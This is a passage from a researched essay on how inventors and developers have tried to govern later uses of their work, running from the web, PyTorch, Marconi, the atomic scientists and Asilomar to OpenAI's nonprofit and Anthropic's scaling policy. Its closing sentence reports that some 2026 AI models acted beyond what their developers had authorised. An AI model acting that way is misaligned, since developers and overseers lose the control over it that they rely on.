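Tim Berners-Lee, by contrast, wanted other people to adopt his design. In 1989 he was working at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, which kept losing track of information because many of its staff stayed only a couple of years. He proposed a system of linked documents that people could read from any computer. By the end of 1990 he had written the first browser and server and designed the web's three basic parts: an address for each page (the URL), the rules for requesting pages (HTTP) and a language for writing them (HTML).

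Tim Berners-Lee's most important choice in designing the web was to let anyone link to any page without asking its owner. Earlier designers of linked documents had often wanted links that worked in both directions, so that no link could break. That would have required keeping track of every link. Berners-Lee accepted broken links, which let the web grow without anyone in charge of it.

On 30 April 1993 CERN put the web's basic software in the public domain. The timing helped, because earlier that year the University of Minnesota had alarmed developers by announcing that some users would have to pay for the server software of Gopher, a rival system that was then more popular. Web traffic overtook Gopher's in 1994, partly because of the fee and partly because the Mosaic browser, also released in 1993, made the web easier to use and showed pictures alongside text. CERN's decision removed one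 reason to hesitate about adopting the web at a time when a small lead could grow quickly.

Much of the web's original design survives. Programmers have revised HTTP and HTML many times, but today's browsers can still open a 1992 copy of the first website. Even the two slashes in a web address remain, although Berners-Lee admitted in 2009 that they were unnecessary. Other parts disappeared early. His first browser let people edit pages as well as read them, but Mosaic only let them read, and most later browsers did the same. He has also lost much of his influence over the standards. He founded the World Wide Web Consortium in 1994 to look after them, but since 2019 the official version of HTML has come from a group run by Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla.

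Berners-Lee is unhappy with much of what people have built on the web. In an open letter for its 35th birthday in March 2024, he complained that a few companies had gained too much power and that a market in personal data was exploiting users. In *Why I gave the world wide web away for free*, an essay in the Guardian in September 2025, he wrote that parts of the web were no longer free. He blamed deliberately addictive algorithms and large platforms that harvest private data. He thinks the web went wrong somewhere between his original vision and the rise of social media.

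The original design made these problems possible, though it did not cause them by itself. HTTP treated each request separately, so a site could not tell whether it had seen a visitor before. In 1994 Lou Montulli, an engineer at the browser company Netscape, invented the cookie, a small file that lets a site recognise a returning browser. Cookies made online shopping baskets practical, and advertisers soon used them to follow people from site to site. The web also gave users no standard place to keep their own data, so each company stored its own copy. Berners-Lee has spent more than a decade on Solid, a system that would let people keep their data in personal stores and decide who may use it. Solid has been far less successful than the web, partly because it has to compete with platforms that developed without it.

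CERN might have tried to prevent this by keeping control of the web and licensing it on condition that nobody used it to track people. But it would have had to foresee the tracking, and developers who had worried about a fee for Gopher might have been just as wary of conditions. Berners-Lee says in his Guardian essay that the web had to be free if everyone was to use it.

### What giving up control does to adoption

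CERN gave away ownership and control together, which makes their effects hard to separate. *Igniting Innovation* (Yue and Nagle, 2025) examines a case in which only control changed. PyTorch is a set of free programming tools that many developers use to build AI models. Meta, the owner of Facebook, ran the project from 2016 and kept the code open to everyone for almost all of that time. In September 2022, it unexpectedly handed control to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit. Outsiders kept the same right to use PyTorch, but Meta could no longer decide its future alone.

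Yue and Nagle tracked 4,138 people who contributed code to PyTorch between April 2020 and September 2023. After the handover, participation by outside companies rose by about 25 per cent and stayed higher. Almost all of the lasting increase came from chip makers. Companies that built applications with PyTorch or offered it through cloud services contributed about as much as before.

Yue and Nagle explain this by the risk of "hold-up", in which one party invests in a relationship and the other later exploits the investor's dependence. A chip maker has to spend money making its chips work with PyTorch. If Meta had stayed in charge, it could later have changed the software in ways that made this work worthless or favoured another chip. An application developer faces less risk because it can keep using the free code.

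Giving up control also had a drawback. Meta's own participation rose at first and then fell sharply, and the total number of contributors grew only slightly. Meta had supplied more than 70 per cent of all code changes during the period, compared with about 7 per cent from the 72 outside companies that Yue and Nagle examined most closely. A fall of about 3 per cent in Meta's changes would therefore cancel out a rise of a quarter in those companies' changes. The two kinds of work aren't interchangeable, though, because code that makes PyTorch run on another company's chips lets more people use it.

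The study measures contributions rather than use, so it can't show that more people adopted PyTorch. ChatGPT appeared two months after the handover, and the boom that followed gave chip makers a separate reason to invest in AI software. Yue and Nagle partly address this by comparing PyTorch with TensorFlow, a similar project that Google still controlled, and they still find a difference between chip makers and other companies. The paper is a draft. Nagle's laboratory receives money from the Linux Foundation, which the authors say had no role in the analysis.

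### What lasts, and whether anyone intended it

The parts of a design that last longest seem to be the ones that other people have to fit their own work around. They can stay the same through decades of improvements to the rest of the design because changing them would disrupt too much of that work. Engineers replaced every moving part of Sholes's typewriter but kept the positions of the keys because typists had learned them. Billions of links still depend on the address format used by CERN's first web server, which is now a museum piece.

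A first developer can therefore influence a technology for a long time without much control over the effects. Sholes wanted to stop typebars jamming, and Rickover wanted to power warships. Berners-Lee came closest to getting what he intended, since anyone can still publish a page and link to any other. But the same openness let companies build the platforms he objects to. A developer that wants its design to spread has a reason to give up control early, as CERN and Meta did, but it then has less power to correct the design later.

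The rules that AI companies now publish for their models' behaviour could last in a similar way if other developers built products around them. This would be much weaker than permanently locking in an AI system's values, because people could still change the rules if they were willing to accept the expense and disruption.

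## What happened when makers tried to govern later use

CERN gave up control of the web so that more people would use it. Other makers tried to influence how people used their work. Guglielmo Marconi's company relied on owning a wireless network, the physicists who helped build the atomic bomb relied on persuasion, and the first genetic engineers wrote safety rules for their own profession. None got everything they wanted, but some got much more than others.

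### Marconi's closed network

Marconi's company, founded in London in 1897, was the first to make a business of wireless telegraphy, which sent Morse code without cables. Its main customers were shipowners. According to the Museum of the History of Science, they had to rent their sets from the company, whose staff operated them and could exchange messages with rival companies' sets only in an emergency.

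The company's shore stations followed the same policy. *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (Howeth, 1963) explains that this gave shipowners a reason to avoid other makes, since a ship with a rival set would have had few stations to communicate with. The American De Forest company leased its sets for much less but had hardly any customers other than coastal ships.

In *Mr. Marconi and His Critics* (1902), a partisan letter in Electrical World and Engineer, Wilfrid Blaydes counted nearly forty land stations with Marconi equipment and only one, at Cuxhaven, with the German Slaby-Arco system. If every station had answered every ship, the owner of either kind of set could have reached all of them, and buyers would have chosen between them on price and quality. Marconi's policy instead gave his system the kind of self-reinforcing lead that Arthur described.

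Marconi wanted a return on an expensive network, and he didn't try to influence what people said over it. Blaydes compared Marconi's rivals to a stranger who taps a telephone company's line and expects a free connection to its subscribers. Marconi offered to discuss terms with anyone who did not infringe his patents, but he expected them to respect "the common-law rights of the first comer".

When the Italian government asked Marconi to relax the policy, he refused in a letter of January 1904. According to Balbi's *Come Marconi influenzò la politica telegrafica italiana*, he claimed that different systems could not communicate, that letting them do so would condone the copying of his patents, that his contracts with other customers contained the same rule, and that no customer had asked him to change it.

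The technical claim was wrong, because by 1906 the US Navy was using eight different systems together and was satisfied with the results. His complaint about copying was more serious, but the courts had hardly begun to test his patents. The American businessman Waterbury (1903) noted in *The International Preliminary Conference to Formulate Regulations Governing Wireless Telegraphy* that inventors in different countries had independently made the same discoveries at almost the same time.

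### How governments opened the network

Early in 1902 Prince Henry of Prussia, the Kaiser's brother, sailed home from the United States on the *Deutschland*, which carried a Slaby-Arco wireless set. According to Howeth, the Marconi station at Nantucket refused to accept the prince's message of thanks to President Roosevelt. Waterbury places the refusal off the Isle of Wight. Blaydes instead says that newspaper operators at Nantucket tried and failed to reach the ship, breaking their contract with Marconi, but agrees that the company would have refused if anyone had asked.

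The Kaiser then called for an international conference. German officials already believed that Britain was using its telegraph cables to spy on Germany and damage its reputation. *How Not to Build a World Wireless Network* (Tworek, 2016) shows that they were partly mistaken, because most of the cables belonged to private, multinational companies. The fear still led the German government to encourage two electrical firms to found Telefunken, a maker of wireless equipment, in 1903. Government contracts supplied 70 to 80 per cent of the company's early revenue.

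At the first conference, in Berlin in August 1903, most delegations wanted coastal stations to accept messages from any ship. Italy objected. Marconi had let the Italian state use his patents for free on condition that its commercial stations dealt only with Marconi equipment for 14 years. Luigi Solari, the most effective Italian delegate, argued that the world should adopt one system for the time being, and implied that it should be Marconi's. Balbi reports that Marconi's company was paying Solari that year. Britain suggested compensating the company through an extra charge on messages from rival sets, but most other delegations rejected any compensation. Neither Britain nor Italy signed the final text.

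More than two dozen countries attended the second conference, in Berlin in October 1906. By then Britain had accepted the principle of open exchange and asked only for exceptions. The third article of the resulting convention, enclosed in *Ambassador Tower to the Secretary of State* (Tower 1906), obliged coastal stations and ships to exchange messages whatever system they used. A government could exempt particular stations, but had to provide others to serve the same area.

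The Americans also wanted ships to accept messages from one another. Tower says the chief British delegate promised to fight this "tooth and nail". The conference put the rule in a separate agreement, which Britain and Italy did not have to sign. Tower gives his own delegation most of the credit for open exchange, though Germany had proposed the article on coastal stations. The convention took effect in July 1908, but the United States did not ratify it until 1912.

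Marconi's company had less power than its network suggested, because it needed a government licence and the use of government telegraph lines. Richard Haldane, the war secretary, told the House of Commons that the company could not do business unless it could send messages on from the coast to London, and that the Post Office controlled the terms (Hansard, 1907). In August 1904, while negotiating those terms, the company had agreed to exchange messages with other systems if Britain joined a convention that required it. Haldane thought the company therefore had no grounds to complain that the government was taking away its rights.

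Stephen Gwynn, an Irish MP, defended the company. He said it had risked £750,000 of capital when anyone else could have done the same, and that a monopoly based on efficiency was no worse than an artist's monopoly of his own talent. He expected competing companies to exchange messages eventually because it would benefit them all. He also warned that the convention's two standard wavelengths, 300 and 600 metres, would preserve an inferior method.

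Gwynn was right that the standard would last. Ships used the 600-metre wavelength for distress calls in Morse code until 1999. But a shared wavelength is useful in an emergency because everyone knows where to listen. The House rejected the motion that Gwynn supported, and the government went ahead with ratification.

In 1909 the Post Office paid £15,000 for all the company's British ship-to-shore stations and the right to use its patents for most domestic purposes for 14 years. The price was 2 per cent of the capital Gwynn had mentioned. Hansard (1909) records the Postmaster-General, Sydney Buxton, telling MPs that the stations would be open to all ships and that no private monopoly should be allowed to develop. The company kept its long-distance stations for transatlantic messages.

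Marconi's business survived this defeat. Ocean Wireless News (1912), a sympathetic trade magazine, counted hundreds of Marconi stations in operation. That same year, Marconi testified at the British inquiry into the sinking of the *Titanic*, whose wireless set belonged to his company. He acknowledged that the company's regulations now applied only where they did not conflict with those agreed in Berlin (British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry, *Testimony of Guglielmo Marconi*). The Berlin conference had also replaced the company's distress signal, CQD, with SOS. Marconi thought CQD was just as good, and many operators continued to send both.

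Without Marconi's policy, governments would probably still have regulated wireless, because nearby stations interfered with one another and most European states already had telegraph monopolies. But they might have done so later and cared less about open exchange. Although Marconi delayed open exchange for several years, and in Italy until 1911, when he agreed to change the contract, his policy also provoked governments into making it a general rule. The company's journal, Marconi Review (1928), called the rule perhaps the most striking decision made in Berlin, and traced to it the principle that wireless is a universal means of communication.

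### The scientists' case against a surprise attack

The army controlled the Manhattan Project's laboratories, uranium and bombs, so the project's physicists could influence how the bombs were used only through their expertise and their access to officials. Some of them used both to argue against dropping the bomb on Japan without warning.

In June 1945 a committee of seven at the project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by the German-born physicist James Franck, finished a secret report on the political consequences of the bomb. The argument of the Franck Report went roughly as follows:

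1. Scientists in other countries understood the basic physics, so the United States could not keep its advantage for long by secrecy. Buying up the world's uranium would not work either.
2. Without an international agreement, an arms race would begin no later than the morning after the United States revealed that it had the bomb.
3. The United States would be especially vulnerable in such a race because so many of its people and factories were in large cities.
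4. An agreement would require trust, and a surprise attack on Japan would destroy much of that trust.

The committee therefore recommended demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the United Nations. If the government thought an agreement was impossible, the committee advised keeping the bomb secret as long as possible, so that other countries would start building their own later.

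The committee expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight to ten years to draw level if the United States kept working hard. The first estimate was very good, because the Soviet Union tested a bomb after about four years. Whether the second was right depends on what counts as drawing level. The Soviet Union tested a modern type of hydrogen bomb in 1955, ten years after the war, but in 1962 it still had far fewer warheads than the United States. The committee also foresaw that the United States would try to build so many weapons that nobody would dare attack it.

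The report forecast the arms race accurately, but that doesn't prove a demonstration would have prevented it. Soviet spies had already reported on the project, so Stalin would have known that the United States had hidden the bomb from the Soviet Union, its ally. A successful demonstration on a desert island might have frightened him as much as Hiroshima did. The report's advice probably offered a better chance of agreement than a surprise attack, but it is hard to say how much better.

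Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. Four senior physicists, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, director of the Los Alamos laboratory, advised the government that they could not think of a demonstration likely to end the war. On 21 June the Interim Committee, which was advising President Truman on the bomb, again concluded that there was no alternative to using it.

### The petition that did not reach Truman

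Leo Szilard, who had signed the Franck Report, tried a moral appeal next. He had done much to get the bomb built, including helping write the 1939 letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that such a weapon might be possible. Szilard had feared that Germany would build one first, but after Germany surrendered in May 1945, he no longer thought the original reason for the project applied.

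In July 1945, seventy Manhattan Project scientists signed Leo Szilard's petition asking Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed terms of surrender and Japan had refused them. Even then, the petition asked him to weigh the moral responsibilities involved. It argued that the American lead brought with it an "obligation of restraint", because using the bomb would weaken the country's moral position when it later tried to control such weapons.

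Szilard asked Edward Teller to collect signatures for the petition at Los Alamos. Teller consulted Oppenheimer, who told him that scientists should leave the question to the politicians, and the petition got no signatures there. Szilard sent it through official channels, but it never reached Truman. Meanwhile, General Groves, the head of the project, looked for evidence that Szilard had broken the secrecy laws and found none.

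The signatories did not speak for all the scientists. Farrington Daniels, the director of the Chicago laboratory, asked 150 of them that month how the United States should use the bomb:

| Preferred course | Share |
|---|---|
| Use it militarily in whatever way would bring surrender at the lowest cost in Allied lives | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then allow another chance to surrender before full use | 46% |
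| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present | 26% |
| Use it only in a public demonstration | 11% |
| Keep it out of combat and keep it as secret as possible | 2% |

The most popular answer, a "military demonstration" in Japan, was ambiguous. It could have meant an explosion over an empty area or over a military target with people in it. But most of the scientists seem to have wanted Japan to have some warning before the United States made full use of the bomb.

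The petition would probably have changed little even if Truman had read it. On 26 July the Allies published the Potsdam Declaration, which set out terms of surrender, and the Japanese government rejected it. Truman could have said that this met the petition's main condition, though Szilard could have replied that the declaration did not mention the atomic bomb or say whether Japan could keep its emperor. Public opinion would not have restrained Truman either. In a poll that *Fortune* magazine published in December 1945, more than three-quarters of Americans approved of the bombings.

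### Civilian control

The scientists had more success once they could speak in public. On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government released an official history of the project by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. The Smyth Report described the physics in some detail and left out most of the engineering. It was Groves's idea, meant partly to mark the limit of what anyone could say. But Smyth wrote that citizens needed such information to choose their country's policy wisely, and his report gave scientists many facts they could legally discuss. The Soviet Union soon published a Russian translation.

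In October 1945 Congress took up the May-Johnson bill, which the War Department had drafted. The bill would have let serving military officers hold senior posts in a new atomic energy agency and set long prison sentences for breaking the agency's secrecy rules. Oppenheimer and some other leading physicists supported the bill at first. Many younger scientists opposed it. They formed local associations, joined them into a national federation and went to Washington to talk to politicians and reporters. In December some of the Chicago group founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

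Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill, which became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It put the laboratories, factories and bombs under a commission of five civilians. The scientists' campaign probably made a difference, because the May-Johnson bill had seemed likely to pass quickly before they objected. They also had powerful allies in several of Truman's advisers, who disliked the May-Johnson bill, and Truman withdrew his support from it.

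The atomic scientists got less openness than they had wanted from the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The act treated information about atomic weapons as secret from the moment anyone produced it, allowed the death penalty for some disclosures, and stopped the United States from sharing its knowledge even with Britain, which had worked on the bomb. Civilian control did not keep the arsenal small either, and the new Atomic Energy Commission made thousands of warheads.

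### The failure of international control

Scientists also helped shape the first American plan for international control. In early 1946 Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, oversaw a report written largely under Oppenheimer's influence. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report argued that inspectors alone could not stop countries from secretly making bombs, because peaceful uses would require the same uranium and many of the same plants.

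It proposed giving an international authority control of the world's uranium mines and all the dangerous plants. Countries could run only the safer activities, so any country caught mining uranium would be breaking the rules, whatever the reason it gave. The authority would spread its plants among different countries. If one government seized the plants on its territory, the others would have a clear warning and would still have plants on theirs.

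Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman appointed to present the plan, made it tougher. On 14 June 1946 he told the United Nations that violators must always be punished and that no country should be able to veto the punishment. The United States would keep its bombs until the system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban and destroy all atomic weapons. He also insisted on keeping the veto.

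Each country's proposal put the risk on the other. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its own programme while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent.

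Baruch's changes made agreement less likely, but the original version might well have failed too. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and he was unlikely to admit foreign managers to Soviet mines and factories. Without the scientists, the United States would probably have offered a less ambitious plan, and the arms race would have followed anyway. The scientists influenced American law and the American negotiating position, but not the use of the bomb or the Soviet decision to build one.

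### The biologists' moratorium

Biologists in the 1970s were in a better position, because they were proposing to restrict their own experiments. They had learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues showed that bacteria would copy such DNA as they multiplied. Nobody knew whether a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus could escape and infect people, but some researchers worried that it might.

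In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten other scientists, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the second would insert DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses. Berg had already postponed an experiment of the second kind after a colleague objected. The letter had no legal force, but as far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

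About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should follow the moratorium. James Watson, who had signed the letter calling for it, now wanted to end it without new restrictions. Others asked how much risk the public would accept. On the last evening, lawyers explained that the scientists and their universities might have to pay damages after an accident, and this seems to have made the participants take the question more seriously.

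The participants agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that matched the estimated danger. Some were physical, from ordinary good laboratory practice up to sealed rooms. Others were biological, such as using bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory. The participants thought a few experiments, including some with genes from very dangerous organisms, should not go ahead yet.

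The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biology, turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in June 1976. For one class of experiments, the guidelines required bacteria so weakened that no more than one in 100 million could be expected to pass on the inserted DNA outside the laboratory. If someone spilled ten billion of them, about a hundred might still pass it on, so the guidelines also required physical precautions. A laboratory that broke the rules could lose its funding. Private companies did not have to follow them, though many said they would.

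The argument continued after the guidelines were issued. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology while a panel of residents studied them. The panel recommended allowing the work with some extra safeguards, and the council agreed. Members of Congress proposed national laws, but none passed. As researchers gained experience and saw no sign of the feared diseases, the NIH relaxed its rules, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments.

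It is therefore hard to say what the moratorium prevented. The danger was probably much smaller than Berg and his colleagues had feared, so without the moratorium the same research might have gone ahead a little sooner and just as safely. Or an alarmed public might have demanded stricter, longer-lasting laws. The researchers certainly influenced how biologists handled modified organisms, and their system of matching precautions to risk still shapes laboratory practice.

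### What Asilomar left out

Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had decided to impose the moratorium and to lift it. The organisers had also chosen to concentrate on laboratory accidents and set aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Berg later defended this choice by saying that time was short and the experiments were about to happen, while the other uses were still remote.

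Leaving biological weapons out of the discussion at Asilomar was a reasonable way to reach agreement in a few days, but the weapons were a nearer threat than the participants knew. The Soviet Union had signed the 1972 treaty banning them but was secretly building up a programme to make them using the new genetics. Discussing weapons at Asilomar would hardly have stopped that programme, since the treaty did not, but it might have led outsiders to look for it sooner.

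In *CRISPR Democracy* (2015), Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha argued that later scientists should not treat Asilomar as a model, because it let experts define the problem as well as solve it. The organisers defined the problem as the escape of dangerous bacteria, which kept other people's ethical doubts about whether anyone should redesign living things off the agenda. Inviting more people to Asilomar could have met Kennedy's complaint, but Jasanoff and her colleagues would also have wanted those people to help choose the questions.

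In February 2025 about 300 people met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 meeting. They included ethicists and social scientists as well as biologists, and the programme covered biological weapons, AI and the release of modified organisms outside the laboratory. The participants did not try to reach a single agreement, as the 1975 meeting had. Commentators marking the anniversary mostly credited the original meeting with practical safety rules and faulted it for its narrow agenda and membership. Many also doubted that a similar meeting would work now that companies do much of the research and far more people can take part in it.

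### Comparing the three attempts

The makers were asking for different things. Marconi wanted rivals to stay off his network, the physicists wanted governments to hold back, and the biologists mostly wanted other biologists to wait. Their circumstances also differed:

| | Marconi's company | Atomic scientists | Genetic engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to go along | Several rival firms and more than two dozen governments | The US government, and the Soviet Union for international control | A small research community that depended on a few public funders |
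| Cost of restraint | Rivals would lose most of the market at sea | The United States might have to fight for longer, and later give up its bombs | Researchers would lose some months and pay for safer laboratories |
| Military value | High, especially for navies | Very high | Low in most participants' eyes, though not in Moscow |
| State backing | Italy, and Britain at first | None against using the bomb, some for civilian control, and only one of the two main powers for international control | Public funders in the United States and elsewhere |

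The biologists had the advantage in every row and came closest to getting what they asked for. The physicists' results fit the same pattern. They failed when they asked a government at war to give up a military advantage, and did better when they asked Congress to put civilians in charge of atomic energy. Marconi's experience suggests that owning a technology doesn't help much if the owner depends on governments that want open access.

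Berg argued in *Nature* in 2008 that publicly funded scientists should work with the public on rules for a new technology as early as possible, because it would be too late once companies dominated the research. The biologists acted just in time by that standard. Boyer helped found Genentech, one of the first companies to use recombinant DNA commercially, in April 1976, two months before the NIH published its guidelines.

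But three cases can't establish a general law. If each of the four circumstances in the table is either favourable or unfavourable, there are 16 possible combinations, and 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible rules for predicting success or failure from them. Three cases with different combinations would still be consistent with 8,192 of those rules. Many of these would be absurd, but several would be sensible. For example, the failure to prevent the bombing of Japan could have been due to the bomb's military value, the sacrifice that restraint required or the lack of official support, because all three were unfavourable.

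The cases aren't independent. Biologists in 1974 knew what had happened to the physicists, and some saw their own field as a chance to act earlier. All three cases are also famous because they led to public conflict or an unusual agreement. If a company quietly refused to sell a dangerous product, or a few researchers dropped an experiment and told nobody, historians may never have heard of it, so a list of well-known attempts would miss that kind of success.

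## What AI developers have controlled so far

AI companies now face the same problem as Marconi, the atomic scientists and the genetic engineers, and nobody yet knows how well they will handle it. They have published detailed promises about how they will develop AI and whom it will benefit. Some of those promises are old enough to compare with what the companies later did.

### Google and the transformer

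The transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's leading language models, came from Google. Eight researchers who had worked on it there introduced it in June 2017 in *Attention Is All You Need*. Most earlier translation systems read a sentence one word at a time, so each step had to wait for the previous one. A transformer compares all the words at once. For each word, it scores how relevant the others are, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to blend in information from those words. In "The cat left the kitchen because it was hungry", a trained system might give "cat" a weight of 0.7 and "kitchen" 0.1 when it interprets "it".

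Because chips can make these comparisons in parallel, anyone who could afford more chips could train a larger model. The paper's best translation model took three and a half days to train on eight graphics chips. The researchers hoped to extend the design to images, audio and video, so they expected it to have uses beyond translation.

Google also released code for the transformer and obtained a patent on it in 2019, but it doesn't seem to have used the patent to stop others from using the design. OpenAI built its first GPT model on the transformer in 2018. By 2023 all eight authors had left Google, several to start AI companies, though one returned in 2024. Google used transformers to improve its search engine and developed a chatbot called LaMDA. It was slow to offer LaMDA to the public, partly because it worried about false or offensive answers. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022,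 and about ten weeks later Google announced a public chatbot of its own.

Secrecy might have delayed Google's rivals, but probably not for long. Researchers in Montreal had helped develop the attention mechanism and published it in 2014, and many other groups were trying to improve on it. Google profited a great deal from the transformer, but it did not decide when the public would first use a capable chatbot or which company would offer it.

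### How distrust of one leader produced the next

OpenAI began partly as a response to Google, which had bought the AI company DeepMind in 2014. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop people from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, said that DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, planned to reach AGI first and use Google's lead to take more time over safety, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI started as a "countervailing force" to Google*. He said that OpenAI's founders, including Musk, Altman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever, did not trust Hassabis with that much power. This account of Hassabis's plan is second-hand, and his rivals' emails are better evidence of their fears than of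 his intentions.

The founders set OpenAI up as a nonprofit in December 2015. In its certificate of incorporation, they promised that it would not exist for anyone's private gain and would seek to open-source its technology "when applicable". In January 2016, Sutskever wrote to Musk that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that it could share the benefits without sharing the science. Musk agreed.

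The founders soon distrusted one another as well. In 2017 they discussed creating a for-profit company, and Musk wanted to control it. Sutskever and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, answered that they shared his fear of Hassabis creating an "AGI dictatorship", and that it would therefore be a bad idea to let Musk become a dictator instead. Musk left the board in February 2018. (Each side in the lawsuit chose which emails to publish, so they give an incomplete picture.)

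Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, left in late 2020 and founded Anthropic with several colleagues in 2021. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to leave with people he trusted and pursue his own. Amodei (2026) explains what he hoped to achieve in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He thought that the risks of AI depended heavily on how people built it, and that a careful company could make its rivals more careful too, because they could copy its published safety methods and would have to match its practices to attract good staff. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of one of its practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that those companies almost always take more interest in the practice after a few such conversations.

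Amodei calls this a "race to the top". He admits that it works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up everyone else. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic is therefore encouraging two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He thinks this is a bad tradeoff because he considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate for superintelligence. He adds that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set an example from second place.

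OpenAI and Anthropic were both founded to make AI development safer, and both became large competitors in it. Anthropic raised a world-record $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to 字母榜's *阿莫迪* (2026). The two companies have made it less likely that Google or anyone else will control AGI alone, as OpenAI's founders intended. They have also increased the pressure to hurry that the race models describe.

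### OpenAI's nonprofit

OpenAI's founders relied on its legal structure to keep it to its mission. It began as a nonprofit, but by 2019 they had concluded that donations could not pay for the computing power it needed. OpenAI then created a company that could take investment but capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. Any return above that would go to the nonprofit, whose board also controlled the company.

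In its 2018 charter, OpenAI had also promised that if a careful, "value-aligned" project came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it instead. It suggested a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival's values were good enough, and it has not announced that any rival has met the conditions.

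In November 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI and offered them jobs. Altman returned five days after his dismissal, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board. The board had the legal right to choose a chief executive, but it could not run the company without the staff.

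In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that its nonprofit give up control in exchange for shares. It said that it needed far more money than expected and that investors wanted ordinary shares. In April 2025 former employees, legal scholars and others published an open letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee the nonprofit, to stop the plan. They argued that the change would remove the public's main legal means of holding OpenAI to its mission. After talks with both officials, OpenAI announced in May that the nonprofit would stay in control.

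OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint and remove the company's directors and received about 26 per cent of its shares. But the restructuring removed the cap on investors' profits. If a first-round investor's $1 million eventually earned $500 million, the old rule would have given the investor $100 million and the nonprofit $400 million. Now the investor would keep it all, and the foundation would profit only from its own shares. The difference is largest if AGI makes OpenAI enormously rich, which is the case the cap was meant for.

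OpenAI can reasonably argue that a quarter of a very valuable company is worth more than a claim on profits that might never exceed the cap, and that without the investment there might have been nothing to share. Critics doubt that the foundation will use its control, because most of the same people sit on both boards, and the events of 2023 give them some reason to. Still, OpenAI's management had wanted to end the nonprofit's control, and the nonprofit formally kept it in 2025 because state officials could enforce the law.

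### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which matched precautions to danger, as biologists had done after Asilomar. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes. In its best-known promise, Anthropic said it would stop training more capable models if it did not have the safeguards that the next level required.

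The policy did affect Anthropic's decisions. In May 2025 the company could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, might help someone make biological or chemical weapons, so it released the model under the policy's next, stricter level of safeguards. Adding safeguards was a much smaller sacrifice than pausing would have been.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the promise to pause. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. It committed instead to publishing safety plans and regular reports on its models' risks.

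Here Anthropic, which had set out to resist competition, adopted the competitive view's main argument. The newsletter Transformer headlined its account "The end of voluntary pauses". The argument may well be right about a pause by one company. But Anthropic could have made it in 2023, when it also had strong rivals, and people who trusted the promise had reason to think it would hold under pressure. The new condition is also hard to meet, because leads among American companies usually last only a few months.

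Anthropic could change its own promise without anyone's permission, whereas OpenAI needed the consent of two attorneys general to change its structure and had to compromise. This suggests that a promise lasts longer when someone outside the company can enforce it, although the two promises were about different things.

### Rules for models and limits on access

Developers have more control over their own products. They decide how their models should behave, who may use them, and when to train or release new ones.

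OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the instructions a model may receive. OpenAI's most basic rules override those of a business that builds on the model, and the business's instructions generally override a user's. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, which instructs Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. This rule addresses the fear of dictatorship that led people to found OpenAI, but Anthropic trains Claude and could change the rule.

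Developers can write rules for a model more easily than they can get the model to follow them. In 2026, some models from leading companies acted beyond what their developers had authorised.

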